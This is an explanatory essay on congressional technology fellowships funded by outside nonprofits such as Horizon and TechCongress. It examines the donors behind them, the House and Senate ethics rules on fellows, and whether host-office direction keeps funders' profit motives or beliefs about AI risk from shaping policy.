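# Does direction by the host office shield outside-funded tech fellows in Congress from their funders' influence?

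## Who pays the fellows and who directs their work

A congressional fellow works full time for a member of Congress or a committee (the host office) for a limited period, while an outside organisation pays the salary. Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since the 1970s. Two newer nonprofits, TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, place technologists there. Horizon, founded in 2022, specialises in artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology and also sends fellows to federal agencies and think tanks. Both nonprofits are sponsoring organisations, which means they choose and pay the fellows. Their money comes from funders, mostly foundations and wealthy individuals.

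Some of these fellows work on AI policy that strongly interests their funders, so people have asked whether the funding buys influence. In a 2025 statement to the Washington Examiner for *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon said that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". It added that it takes no policy positions and that its donors and fellows span the ideological spectrum. Under TechCongress' instructions, *How to host a fellow*, an office interviews and hires a fellow through its own process, without clearing the choice with anyone, and the supervisor does not have to check in with TechCongress afterwards.

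One view is that direction by the host office, backed by congressional ethics rules, keeps funders out of the fellows' work. Critics, most prominently in Politico's 2023 reporting, reply that a funder's outlook can shape policy even if no one gives a fellow an order.

The claim concerns only what a fellow does after arriving at the office. The host office has much less say in who becomes a fellow and who pays for the fellowship.

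### Why Congress takes experts it does not pay

In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, whose analysts had studied scientific and technical questions for members since the 1970s. Members' own offices have little expertise of this kind. In October, Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, for the AI news site Transformer, that no House member appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first. His recruit has the title of fellow, but the position is on his own staff. Moran said that in every other office, the person who handles AI also handles several other subjects.

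Those generalists usually get technical knowledge from committee staff, who brief the committee's members. The party in power hires most of the committee staff, so a member in the minority, or one without a seat on the right committee, gets little of this help. Moran sits on none of the committees that matter most for AI legislation.

Low pay makes the government's shortage of AI expertise hard to fix. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* says that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government, and attributes this to slow hiring and salaries far below the private sector's. The document is a recommendation that donors fund Horizon, but few people dispute the shortage. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who generally opposes AI regulation, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI.

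A free engineer is very attractive to an office on a fixed allowance. That is a good reason for the arrangement to exist, but it may also discourage offices from looking closely at who pays the engineer.

### From application to placement

Horizon alone decides who becomes a Horizon fellow. Its call for the 2027 class, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Most offers go out by the end of November, months before matching with host offices begins. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, and in its first tax return it reported applying conflict-of-interest policies when selecting fellows.

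Horizon then trains the fellows for about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online, ending with a weekend in Washington. Fellows learn how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers, and they hear from guest speakers. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in an interview (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Horizon does not "impart policy positions on fellows". But Horizon chooses the curriculum and the speakers without input from host offices.

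In April and May the fellows look for a placement. Each fellow decides which hosts to approach, Horizon makes introductions and helps with interview preparation, and each host decides whether to make an offer. No office has to take a Horizon fellow. According to Horizon, most fellows get more than one offer and take the one that best fits their goals, so they have a say in which office will direct their work. For example, a fellow who cares about export controls on chips can go to a member who is already working on them.

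The host office begins directing a fellow's work only at the last stage, the placement, which lasts twelve months with a possible second term. According to Binghamton University's copy of the call, the host "fully" supervises and directs the work. Zwetsloot described Horizon's part during the year as an occasional conversation about career support. A fellow can also spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress, or the reverse.

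Horizon pays its fellows throughout the fellowship. For 2027 the base salary is $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, who typically have twelve or more years of experience. Everyone also gets a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits and smaller sums for professional development and relocation. Junior fellows get $78,000 but can only go to think tanks, so congressional offices host only fellows from the two better-paid grades. In 2023 the base for most fellows was $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon tried not to pay so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

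Horizon has had more than a hundred fellows, but most have not worked in Congress. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones as of 2025.

TechCongress works only with Congress and has had 95 fellows, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. It also selects its fellows itself, though reviewers read the first round of applications without names. Fellows start on the payroll in January and do three weeks of full-time orientation, which includes visits to universities, civil society groups and technology companies. They then spend another three weeks finding a placement. The fellowship lasts ten or eleven months for early-career fellows and about a year for senior fellows, who have eight or more years of experience.

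Some of TechCongress's rules give the host office more freedom than Horizon's published terms do, or at least state that freedom more explicitly. The office and the fellow agree on the fellow's portfolio, and TechCongress "strongly" encourages technology work but does not require it. An office can host only one TechCongress fellow at a time and generally cannot host another the following year. This rule is meant to stop fellows from standing in for permanent staff, but it also makes it harder for one sponsoring organisation to keep a continuous presence in an office. However, TechCongress encourages fellows to use the interviews to find out whether an office's priorities and politics match their own, so the choice is still mutual.

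TechCongress fellows must also sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict of interest. TechCongress's definition of a conflict covers the applicant's activities, affiliations and sources of support, and the financial interests of a partner or dependants. It does not mention TechCongress's own donors.

### Where Horizon's money comes from

Horizon's fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*. It is a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Part of that movement prioritizes existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe.

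In 2022 Open Philanthropy announced the first class of what it called "our Technology Policy Fellowship". Of the 15 fellows, ten went to think tanks, three to the executive branch and two to the Senate. Open Philanthropy put nearly $3 million into that class. Zwetsloot, who had no charity of his own at the time, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he ran the project independently and that the relationship was "hands-off" from the start. The plan was always for Horizon to become a separate organisation with several funders, including Open Philanthropy.

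Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists the gifts to Horizon that other nonprofits reported in their tax filings. These gifts total $30.1 million for 2022 to 2024. More than half of that came through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose sponsor appears in the filings as the giver, so the person who put the money in can stay unnamed.

| Giver in the filings | Year listed | Amount | Whose money |
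|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | 2023 | $11,837,990 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | 2022 | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy, so mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2022 | $6,451,344 | Unnamed, possibly Open Philanthropy |
| National Philanthropic Trust | 2024 | $7,527,232 | Unnamed |
| Vanguard Charitable | 2024 | $3,398,603 | Unnamed |
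| Daffy and Morgan Stanley funds | 2023–24 | $305,000 | Unnamed |
| Four smaller givers | 2023–24 | $454,741 | The Guardian of Angels, Packard and Maurice Amado foundations; Giving What We Can |

The first two rows together make up $11.9 million, or 39.7% of the total. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* lists Tuna as president of Good Ventures and Moskovitz as its secretary and treasurer. The foundation has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's staff for recommendations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*.

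The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $6.5 million is harder to trace to a donor. LittleSis' *Open Philanthropy Project and Silicon Valley Community Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship*, an entry in a database of links between powerful people and organisations, reproduces an older statement by Open Philanthropy that it typically recommended grants to its own donor-advised fund at the foundation, and that the fund's money came primarily from Tuna and Moskovitz. The timing is also consistent with the gift coming from that fund, since Horizon was only just separating from Open Philanthropy in 2022. But the foundation holds accounts for many of the richest people in technology, and any of them could have made the gift.

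Horizon's own accounts add to the puzzle, because they leave no room for another $6.5 million in 2022, 2023 or 2024. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which republishes the tax returns, gives Horizon's 2022 income as $11,937,990, exactly the sum of the Good Ventures gift and the Action Fund's $100,000. (Databases list the Good Ventures gift under 2023 probably because the foundation's tax year ran from July 2022 to June 2023.) Total contributions in 2023 were only $3.9 million, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. In 2024 the other listed gifts account for all but about $1.5 million of Horizon's income. Perhaps the two organisations booked the money differently, or one of the filings contains a mistake.

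The share of Horizon's recorded money traceable to Moskovitz and Tuna therefore depends on how this gift is counted. Their share is about 40% if the gift came from someone else, 61% if it came from Open Philanthropy, and about 51% if it never reached Horizon and is left out of the total. The true share could be higher than 61%, because another $11.2 million came through donor-advised funds in 2024 from people the filings do not name, and Open Philanthropy lists such funds among its usual channels. Some of these donors may have no connection to Open Philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as a supporter, for example, but the filings show no gift under that name, so its money may have come through one of these funds. The total also omits the nearly $3 million for the first class, apparently because Open Philanthropy spent it before Horizon had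 its own books.

Horizon's income in 2022 came entirely from Good Ventures and the Action Fund, but none of its income in 2023 and 2024 visibly did, so a single percentage for the three years is misleading. Horizon spent only $9.7 million over the three years, less than the one gift from Good Ventures, so that gift could have paid for all of Horizon's work through 2024. That makes it hard to treat Moskovitz and Tuna as just one funder among many over that period.

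The reserves also help Horizon's case, though. At the end of 2024 it held $19.9 million, nearly four years of spending at that year's rate, so it can risk displeasing a donor. The Good Ventures gift was for general support, and Horizon's 2022 return shows no donor restrictions on the money it held.

### What the organisations refuse

Under Horizon's written fundraising policy, as Zwetsloot described it to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the organization works independently of its donors and turns down money from prospective donors who seem to want to fund the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Horizon also says it accepts no government or corporate funding, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), a profile on fundsforNGOs, a site for grant seekers.

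The policy depends on Horizon's own judgment of a donor's motives. Because it uses the word "specific", a donor who wanted a fellow to work on a particular licensing bill would violate it, but one who wanted more people in Washington who know about AI, and expected them to take its dangers seriously, would not.

TechCongress reportedly took a different approach. It is said to have started with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and since then to have taken no corporate money and let no funder supply more than 20% of its budget. Horizon would have far exceeded that cap in 2022. TechCongress's guides for applicants and host offices don't name donors or mention the cap, so the rule deserves less weight than one that outsiders can check against accounts. If TechCongress follows the rule, it is a stricter safeguard than Horizon's in one respect, because nobody has to guess at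 a donor's motives.

The two organisations' funding is also partly connected. A Cause IQ profile based on Horizon's return for 2023 lists a $240,000 "fellowship grant" from Horizon to TechCongress. Horizon began that year with $11.7 million, essentially all of it from Good Ventures, and took in another $3.9 million in contributions. Some of Moskovitz and Tuna's money has therefore very probably reached TechCongress through Horizon.

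## What the ethics rules require of the host office

The congressional ethics rules on fellows govern which tasks a host office may assign and what it must report about a fellow's pay. They don't cap what one donor may give a sponsoring organisation. The House and the Senate have separate rules, and the Senate's are stricter.

### The House rule

In the House, a privately paid fellow is an exception to a ban on private support for official business. Since 1977, House Rule 24 has prohibited "unofficial office accounts", private money that tops up a member's official allowance. The commission that proposed the rule had concluded that neither corporations nor anyone else should pay for the House's official business. A House committee then extended the ban to free services, because it saw "no logical distinction" between giving an office money and giving it labour. The House Committee on Ethics'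 *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022), an updated version of a 1990 letter to members, recounts this history. By that reasoning alone, no office could accept an engineer whose salary comes from a nonprofit.

House ethics rules allow fellowships that mainly educate the fellow, rather than mainly help the office, and that give no undue advantage to special interest groups. In *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022), part of the current House Ethics Manual, the House Committee on Ethics derives its rule on assignments from the second condition. An office should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization", or to anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated, such as an employer. The committee exempts only the benefit of broadening the fellow's own knowledge.

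The committee words this test differently in different places. In one of its examples, a pharmaceutical company keeps paying a scientist while she spends a year with the House Science Committee. The ethics committee allows this provided she does not work on legislation that will "directly benefit" the company, a wording that omits indirect benefits. But its advice on fellows from abroad tells offices not to assign them "any matter of interest" to their employer or sponsor, and presents this as the same condition that other fellows face. The three wordings would often give the same answer for the drug company's scientist, but they give very different answers for an AI specialist whose sponsor exists to bring AI specialists into government.

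The manual's definition of a fellow also fits the newer programmes badly. It describes someone in a mid-career programme who still receives "usual compensation" from an employer, but Horizon and TechCongress fellows have no employer to go back to, and many are early in their careers. Still, another of the committee's examples is a visiting fellow who lives on a programme's stipend, and the committee lets the office accept that person on the usual terms.

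The member is responsible for following the rule, because a fellow whom the House does not pay is not a House employee. The committee concedes that, technically, nobody can enforce House rules against such a fellow. It recommends in *Who is Subject to the Gift Rule?* (2022) that offices make these fellows follow all House rules anyway, and elsewhere that offices get the fellow to agree to behave in a way that reflects well on the House. The guidance is slightly unclear because the committee also writes that a "paid" fellow must obey the full code of conduct, without specifying whether the pay has to come from the House.

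The committee encourages members to ask it for guidance on a fellowship programme but doesn't require them to. The past violations and complaints described in its manual involved volunteers and outside advisers, several of them connected with Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker. In one case the committee objected that a volunteer's role as an "informal advisor" was not part of a clearly defined educational programme. Horizon and TechCongress could easily answer that objection. The committee also warned that people who offer free help may have their own agendas, and it repeated the ban on benefits to sponsors for that reason.

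### The Senate rule and its two forms

Senate Rule 41, whose text is in the U.S. Senate's *Political Fund Activity; Definitions*, binds the fellow directly. A Senate office may not use someone's full-time services for more than ninety days in a calendar year unless that person is on the Senate's staff, works for another part of the government, or agrees in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct exactly as an employee would. Fellows from outside the government make this agreement by signing form 41.4. For the purposes of the code, the Senate then treats them as employees who earn whatever their sponsor pays them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices*, the Senate's conflict-of-interest provisions apply to any fellow, so they also cover someone who leaves before the ninety days are up.

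The fellow's supervisor has to file a separate report, form 41.6, if the fellow serves more than four weeks and is paid by someone other than the federal government. It lists the source and amount of the pay. The supervisor files it when the fellow starts, at the end of every calendar quarter and when the fellow leaves, so a January-to-December fellowship should produce several reports. Both forms go to the Senate's Office of Public Records. TechCongress tells host offices about the report and gives them thirty days from the fellow's arrival to file the first one.

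In a January 2021 guide for office administrators, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics makes the supervising senator responsible for deciding whether a fellowship is mainly educational or mainly a way to get the office's official work done. Fellows paid above a threshold ($132,552 in 2021) must also disclose their personal finances. Horizon's senior fellows earn well above the 2021 figure.

The Senate's ethics manual bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the "individual company or industry providing such funding". The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has investigated these fellowships, quotes the manual in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* (2016). The office must also avoid even the appearance of a conflict between a fellow's Senate duties and responsibilities to the sponsor. The limit on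 assignments is broader than the House rule in that an issue only has to relate to the funder's interests, but narrower in that it mentions only companies and industries.

A House host office has to apply the exception to House Rule 24 that allows fellowships, and a Senate host office has to apply Senate Rule 41 and the Senate ethics manual. Politico's 2023 reporting instead put fellows on Capitol Hill under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers temporary staff exchanges between the federal government and other employers. Neither the House committee's guidance on fellows nor the text of Rule 41 mentions that Act.

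### How well Senate offices comply

POGO examined all 2,014 forms on file at the Office of Public Records as of 22 April 2016, the oldest from 1988. It first reported that about 27% of the forms lacked the source of the fellow's pay. In later publications it put the figure at about 16%, probably because it had counted only the supervisors' reports and not the agreement forms, which don't require the payer's name. About 17% of the supervisors' reports lacked the amount of pay.

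POGO's follow-up, *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, reviewed another 630 forms. These included 442 reports that the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018, and about 14% of those did not name the source of pay. This was little improvement, even though the first investigation had publicised the problem.

Missing forms were a bigger problem than incomplete ones. POGO found them by comparing the Senate's records with sponsoring organisations' published lists of former fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which helps many scientific societies place fellows, listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018. Only 42% of those fellows had submitted at least one of the two forms, and 30% had submitted both. For the American Political Science Association's 89 placements from 2010 to 2018, the figures were 37% and 26%. A few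 fellows may have stayed too briefly to need the agreement form, but that can't explain gaps of this size. Senator Ron Wyden's office filed 82 forms from 1997 to 2000 and none from 2001 to 2011, although it still hosted fellows.

POGO suspected ignorance more than concealment, because congressional staff turn over quickly and the Senate's ethics training materials did not mention the forms. Its counts stop in 2018, so compliance may have improved since then.

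Even a complete form can mislead readers about who sponsors a fellow. A fellow in Senator Jon Tester's office in 2010–11 named AAAS, a general scientific society, as the source of pay, although the sponsor was IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation that has its own policy goals and makes recommendations on energy policy.

A fellow's report can be accurate without naming the funders of the organization that sent the fellow. The Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies sent four fellows to Congress in 2017 and 2018, and their reports accurately named the institute. The reports did not have to mention its fellowship sponsors, which included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. Similarly, an accurate report for a Horizon fellow names Horizon but need not mention its funder, Open Philanthropy.

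POGO also found fellows whose work overlapped with their sponsors' interests. Sandia National Laboratories paid a fellow $124,000 to work in 2015–16 for the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, which has jurisdiction over Sandia. Sandia is a nuclear weapons laboratory that a Lockheed Martin subsidiary then ran for the government. In April 2016 the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, thanked the fellow by name for work on a large energy bill. The bill did not mention Sandia, but it dealt with power grid security, a field in which Sandia says it plays "a key role".

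The case is weaker than it first looks. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, POGO analyst Tim Stretton concedes that the bill was long and that the fellow may have avoided everything to do with Sandia. Sandia told POGO that its fellows never work on issues that affect the laboratories. Stretton still insists that there was an appearance of a conflict, which the Senate manual also tells offices to avoid.

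Another fellow who worked on the same bill is a closer parallel to the technology fellows, because his sponsor, the American Nuclear Society, was a nonprofit with a cause. The society paid him $60,000. He wrote on its blog that he had worked on the bill and hoped to contribute to several nuclear policies. The society had lobbied for a measure that senators added to the bill, and it endorsed the result. POGO thought this appeared to violate Senate ethics rules. The society replied that it had an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows during their time in Congress.

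### Whether the House has adopted disclosure

For years the House had no equivalent of the Senate's forms. In *Congress: Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows* (2016), POGO and five other groups, including the National Taxpayers Union, asked members to require disclosure of who pays each fellow and how much. They pointed out that House members and staff already had to disclose trips that outsiders paid for.

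Stretton repeated the request in his testimony, at a time when the House still kept no records on fellows. The testimony is undated, but he addressed it to Derek Kilmer and William Timmons as chairman and vice chairman of the House's modernization committee, which they led together in 2021 and 2022. He may have submitted it for the committee's 29 April 2021 hearing on internships and fellowships, though he was not a witness. Besides House disclosure, he wanted both chambers to enforce their rules and put the forms online. He also proposed that former fellows wait a year before lobbying the office where they had served.

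TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, appeared at the hearing. In his *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), he asked the House for a public, regularly updated register of fellows, with their offices and areas of expertise. He mainly wanted to help congressional staff find experts, but outsiders could also have used the register to see where fellows worked. That July the committee recommended a coordinator for interns and fellows, and better access to phones and laptops. The Congressional Institute's *The Select Committee's Recommendations to Increase Staff Capacity, Diversity, and Inclusion* (2021) lists no recommendation to disclose who pays the fellows.

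The House tightened its procedures on 3 January 2026, and security was a large part of the reason. The Sergeant at Arms, who is responsible for House security, had warned in a report that "the lack of knowledge about who funds fellowships could create a significant vulnerability". Someone who wanted to infiltrate Congress could offer an office a fellow. The Committee on House Administration's *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives* (2025) describes the new procedure. An office must sign a form certifying that the fellowship complies with a set of House rules and submit it to the Sergeant at Arms at least two days before the fellow starts. Without the form, the fellow gets no House ID or computer account.

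This is better enforcement than the Senate's, because a fellow can't do much without a badge or an email account. But the committee's description includes no requirement to name the funder, or even the sponsoring organisation, or to publish the form. The House now has a record of its fellows but, judging by that description, has not adopted the disclosure POGO asked for.

The new rules also limit a fellow to twelve months within a five-year period. That appears to rule out spending both years of an extended Horizon fellowship in the same House office.

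### A fellow drafts a licensing rule

Both chambers seem to have written these rules with companies in mind. A hypothetical case shows how the rules apply when a foundation provides the money.

Suppose a foundation worried about existential risk from AI funds a nonprofit that pays an engineer to work in a congressional office for a year. The foundation has argued publicly that companies should need a government licence to train the most powerful AI systems. The nonprofit takes no position on licensing. The member already likes the idea and asks the engineer to draft a bill. Nobody at the foundation or the nonprofit has discussed it with the engineer.

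In the House, the sponsor is clearly the nonprofit. The foundation matters under the rule on assignments only if the engineer is "affiliated" with it, and a salary paid from the foundation's grant is a weak affiliation. The ban on undue advantage for special interests could in principle apply to the foundation, but the House committee doesn't define a special interest in its guidance on fellows. In the Senate, the office would have to ask who is "providing such funding", which could require it to look beyond the nonprofit to the foundation. But a foundation is neither a company nor an industry. If its donor held a large stake in an AI company that licensing would protect from smaller competitors, a senator would find the assignment much harder to defend.

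Neither organisation would make money from the bill, so the engineer can draft it if "benefit" means only financial gain. The House committee's pharmaceutical example supports that reading. But the words "direct or indirect" suggest a broader one, as does the exemption for the fellow's own knowledge, which would be odd if only money counted. Most people would also say that a foundation that spends millions of dollars to get AI regulated benefits when Congress regulates it.

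The House can't have meant to bar a fellow just because drafting a famous bill would help the nonprofit raise money. Any fellow who does good work makes the sponsor look good, so that standard would exclude every fellow who does good work.

POGO set strict rules for the fellowship it ran in 2018 and 2019. Fellows agreed not to work on any issue that would directly or indirectly benefit POGO. During the fellowship, POGO talked to them only about pay, personnel matters and administration, and it published each fellow's stipend, host office and length of stay. Finalists had to disclose their affiliations, and some fellows had to sell assets or withdraw from particular work. Stretton calls this the "gold standard" and reports that it was not an undue burden. When people ask why an office would want an expert who can't work in their own field, he answers that the programmes exist to educate the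 fellow, not to supply free labour. On this view, fellows would leave bills in their own field, such as the licensing bill, to someone else.

But even POGO can't have applied the strict view to every policy goal. It called its recruits Congressional Oversight Fellows (*Announcing First Class of Congressional Oversight Fellows*), and government oversight is POGO's entire cause. If advancing the sponsor's cause counted as a benefit, those fellows could hardly have worked on oversight. POGO presumably meant something narrower, such as work on the sponsor's own proposals or interests. Yet it treated the overlap between the American Nuclear Society's positions and its fellow's bill as evidence of a conflict.

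Congress has mostly behaved as if experts may work in their fields. Scientific societies have sent it scientists for half a century, and TechCongress openly encourages host offices to assign its fellows technology policy work. At a 2021 hearing, Kilmer said that Congress "desperately needs the expertise that fellows can provide" (House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*, 2022). On this more permissive reading, the engineer may draft the bill because the member wants it and neither organisation profits. This is probably the only reading under which a technology fellowship is worth having, but it means the rules barely address a funder who wants a policy rather than a profit.

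The member chooses between these readings. A House member may ask the ethics committee for advice but can go ahead without it, and the supervising senator decides whether the fellowship is mainly educational. In the example, the member is getting a year of free work and already wants the bill. The ethics rules therefore add little independent protection, because they and host-office direction both depend on the same office's judgment.

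The educational test is also a problem for the office, because it is harder to pass when the office lacks the engineer's expertise. If nobody else there understands AI well enough to draft the bill, the engineer is doing the office's official work, and the exception for fellowships is not supposed to cover programmes that mainly do such work.

The public can learn very little about these arrangements. In the Senate, the supervisor's report, if filed, gives the nonprofit's name and the engineer's pay. When Stretton testified, the Senate did not put the forms online, so people had to go to the Office of Public Records to read them. The rule doesn't require the report to name the foundation or the bill. POGO could connect its fellows to the energy bill only because senators had thanked them in public or the fellows had written about the work themselves. In the House, the form goes to the Sergeant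 at Arms. Anyone who learned the nonprofit's name could look for the foundation in tax filings, but they would not show it if the gift came through a donor-advised fund.

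## How a funder's outlook could reach Congress without giving orders

Much of what the public knows about who pays for AI fellows comes from two 2023 reports by Brendan Bordelon in Politico. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October, showed that Horizon fellows, paid with Open Philanthropy's money, were working in the offices that mattered most for AI legislation. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's chief allies on the subject, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

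In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (3 December 2023), Bordelon reported that five AI companies had also helped to fund six new AI fellows in Senate offices through the scientific society AAAS. Heinrich and Rounds each took one of the six in addition to their Horizon fellow.

Bordelon described no case in which a funder told a fellow what to do, so the critics' case rests on less direct routes.

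### Profit and belief

Some critics accuse the funders of protecting their investments, and others accuse them of spreading a belief about AI. News coverage often merges the two accusations. Lazzaro's Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) retold the October report as a story about Silicon Valley quietly swaying officials from the inside.

The financial accusation against Open Philanthropy rests on its ties to two companies. Moskovitz, its main donor, took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licensing would entrench the leading ones. Stretton, of the watchdog POGO,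 said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. He thinks fellows should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that the official on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company. He also argued that rules for the most powerful systems would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. That is true of start-ups that build weaker systems, but one trying to catch up with the leaders would need a licence just as it began to compete with them, so Raji's worry remains. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

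Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into his philanthropy, which makes personal enrichment an unlikely motive, though his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. Someone who sincerely feared that AI could cause human extinction would probably fund the same fellowships without owning any shares, so the grants are poor evidence of a profit motive. The accusation of a profit motive is much stronger against the companies backing the AAAS fellows, which sell AI products. Stretton asked how people would feel if Bank of America paid for staff on the committee that oversees banks.

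The accusation about belief doesn't depend on anyone's investments. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, think that Open Philanthropy's concern with existential risk draws Congress away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation, and damage to copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian said that Congress has little patience for technology and may legislate on AI only once, so it might deal only with whatever comes first on the agenda. If so, people who sincerely worry about existential risk could still help the industry by delaying rules that would cost it money now.

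A spokesperson for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funds, replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. Analysts can do both, but a Senate office with only one person working on AI may have to choose between them. Levine added that Open Philanthropy funds many AI policy groups that don't share its concerns about catastrophe.

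In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, alleged that effective altruist donors had spent $1 billion to turn the public against AI. His allegation, as reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), included no evidence about congressional fellows.

### The choice of subject

Before an office can direct an AI fellow, someone has to decide to pay for an expert in AI rather than, say, housing. The AAAS cohort is an unusually clear example because Bordelon traced the idea to Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At dinner with the head of AAAS in July 2023, Mundie pointed out that the next regular class of fellows would not start until September 2024, by which time Congress might already have written rules for AI. AAAS seldom runs fellowships on a single issue, but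 it agreed within weeks, and the six fellows were in the Senate by October.

Mundie asked friends for money, and many of them ran technology companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the funding, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals supplied the rest. Horizon doesn't accept corporate money, but it contributed $150,000 to the same programme as these five companies, from what its director, Zwetsloot, called "leftover general funds". Impala, a database of nonprofits, lists a larger sum, $544,000, from Horizon to the Federation of American Scientists, which funds technology staff in federal agencies.

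AAAS said that the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where the fellows went. Mundie said that he had acted on his own initiative, and that good policy requires talking to people who build the technology. Neither reply addresses the choice of AI as the subject. AAAS placed more than 270 other fellows across the government that year without this corporate money, and it added six AI specialists because Mundie, who had ties to two AI companies, suggested it and helped find the funds.

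Directing a fellow's work can't stop funders from influencing Congress through their choice of which experts to pay for. An office may turn down an AI expert or give the expert other work, but it can't host a specialist in algorithmic discrimination if nobody will pay for one. In September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups worried about civil rights held a briefing on Capitol Hill. That was a single event, while fellowship funders had people working in the offices full time. Raji said the groups were at a large disadvantage.

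Still, a funder can pay for AI expertise without paying for one view of AI. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* listed AI ethics, intellectual property and human rights among the AAAS fellows' subjects. According to TechCongress' *Meet the January 2024 Fellows*, a fellow in Representative Don Beyer's office was to cover automation, ethics and data privacy as well as cybersecurity. Raji and Venkatasubramanian want Congress to spend more time on subjects like these. To tilt an office towards existential risk, a funder would also have to influence which experts become fellows or what they believe.

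### Selection and training

The best evidence that a funder's outlook affected selection is a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, when the fellowship was still Open Philanthropy's own project. Politico found that Open Philanthropy used the document to invite candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and in technology's long-term effects. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's fellowship page no longer has the sentence about catastrophic risks.

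Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and Levine said that Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even in the first year. The document doesn't prove either of them wrong, because it welcomed people with an interest but didn't require a belief. But anyone who read it before applying would have known what the funder cared about.

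The first class of fellows had mixed backgrounds. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published, three of the 15 had worked at research centres concerned with existential or long-term risks, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At least two others had worked on bias or fairness in AI, and one of them had been an organiser with Data for Black Lives, which later helped convene the civil rights briefing. Neither of the two fellows who went to Congress had a listed background in existential risk. One came from the chipmaker Nvidia, and the other had studied AI ethics and worked on consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission.

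There is less evidence about later fellows. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views on effective altruism vary widely, and some fellows have published essays criticising predictions of an AI apocalypse. A biased selection process would be unlikely to choose people who write such essays, but we can't infer from them what most fellows think.

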